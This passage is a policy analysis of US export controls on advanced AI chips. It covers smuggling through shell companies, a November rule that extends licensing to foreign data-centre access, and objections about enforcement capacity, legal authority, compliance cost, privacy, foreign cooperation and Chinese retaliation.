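If a shell company ships chips for a year and takes two weeks to replace, *B* is 4%. If the smugglers instead lose a supplier that took a year to win over, *B* is 50%. Closing the shell but leaving its supplier alone therefore does little more than delay the next shipment. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it matters whether a case reaches the people who approve orders at the server maker.

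A general rule can achieve more than a list of named companies. When BIS lists one data-centre company, that company's tenants can move to a similar one. Under the November rule, every large foreign data-centre company needs a licence to serve those tenants on the same scale, so moving takes longer. Companies outside the rule, such as those using only Chinese chips, can't offer the same product.

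Earlier controls shifted the chip trade within Asia. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers. Patel estimated in January 2025 that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of this growth served American companies and did not involve diversion, but he thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

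The November rule affected B300 rents and brought thousands of the chips onto the resale market within days, which suggests that some Chinese tenants lost access. But owners in a hurry to sell may not vet buyers carefully, and surplus data-centre servers are what smugglers need. The five-country licence covers resale inside Malaysia or Singapore, but BIS can enforce it only if it learns of the sale.

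### Objections

BIS may not have enough people for this work. It now has to decide case by case on new shipments to five countries and on existing leases, many of which need an answer by 17 February. It listed Megaspeed 17 months after NVIDIA banned the company. The rule reduces the number of staff BIS needs by making sellers do the first checks, and the monthly reports should help BIS choose where to look. BIS still needs inspectors to find out whether the answers are true. If licences arrive late, lawful services will have to stop or operate at legal risk.

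The rule's legal authority is also uncertain. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that WilmerHale doubts BIS can impose every part of the rule without the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House of Representatives, by a large majority in January 2026. BIS can reply that it is attaching conditions to hardware it already controls. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that a data centre lawfully imported two years ago.

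Lawful users will bear some of the burden. According to Katten, a European data centre can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, but it will have to ask those customers about their owners, and its lenders may ask too. Large companies can spread the cost of a compliance department over many contracts, but small cloud firms can't, so these duties may reduce the number of intermediaries. The 12 million TPP limit exempts small tenants from the licence requirement, but they will still have to answer questions about their owners.

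American clouds gain a more direct advantage from the five-country exemption, because a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence whereas Microsoft files a report. The best argument for the exemption is that US prosecutors can reach a company in Seattle much more easily than one in Johor. But Hao Global was a Texas company and still smuggled. The exemption may also make American front companies more valuable, so BIS has good reason to check the ultimate parents named in the monthly reports.

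Asking about customers' customers also raises privacy problems. A cloud firm may have to give its supplier a list of clients, and NVIDIA's partners include companies that compete with each other. Checks on model users can be more intrusive, since they may require identity documents, which are a target for theft. Requiring every model provider to identify every end user would also be hard to reconcile with services such as DuckDuckGo's, which are designed to keep users anonymous. Limiting the checks to large customers would avoid most of these problems, but it would miss a malicious user who needs only a few answers from a model.

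Foreign governments may object to the United States regulating data centres on their territory. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may impose import restrictions or a lower export-control status on countries that tolerate evasion. Cooperation could produce better information than threats. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. Comparing the two would reveal, for example, a company that had imported 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 3,000, and Malaysian inspectors could then visit the site.

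China can retaliate, and has already made some controls harder to keep. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged tracking features in the H20 chip and cited American proposals for location checks. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any such features. If location checks became compulsory, NVIDIA could therefore lose lawful sales, although a buyer with no plans to move the chips loses little by revealing which country they are in. The United States suspended its 50% ownership rule as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports. Because it needed the minerals, the United States gave up, at least for a time, a way to apply its controls to listed companies' subsidiaries.
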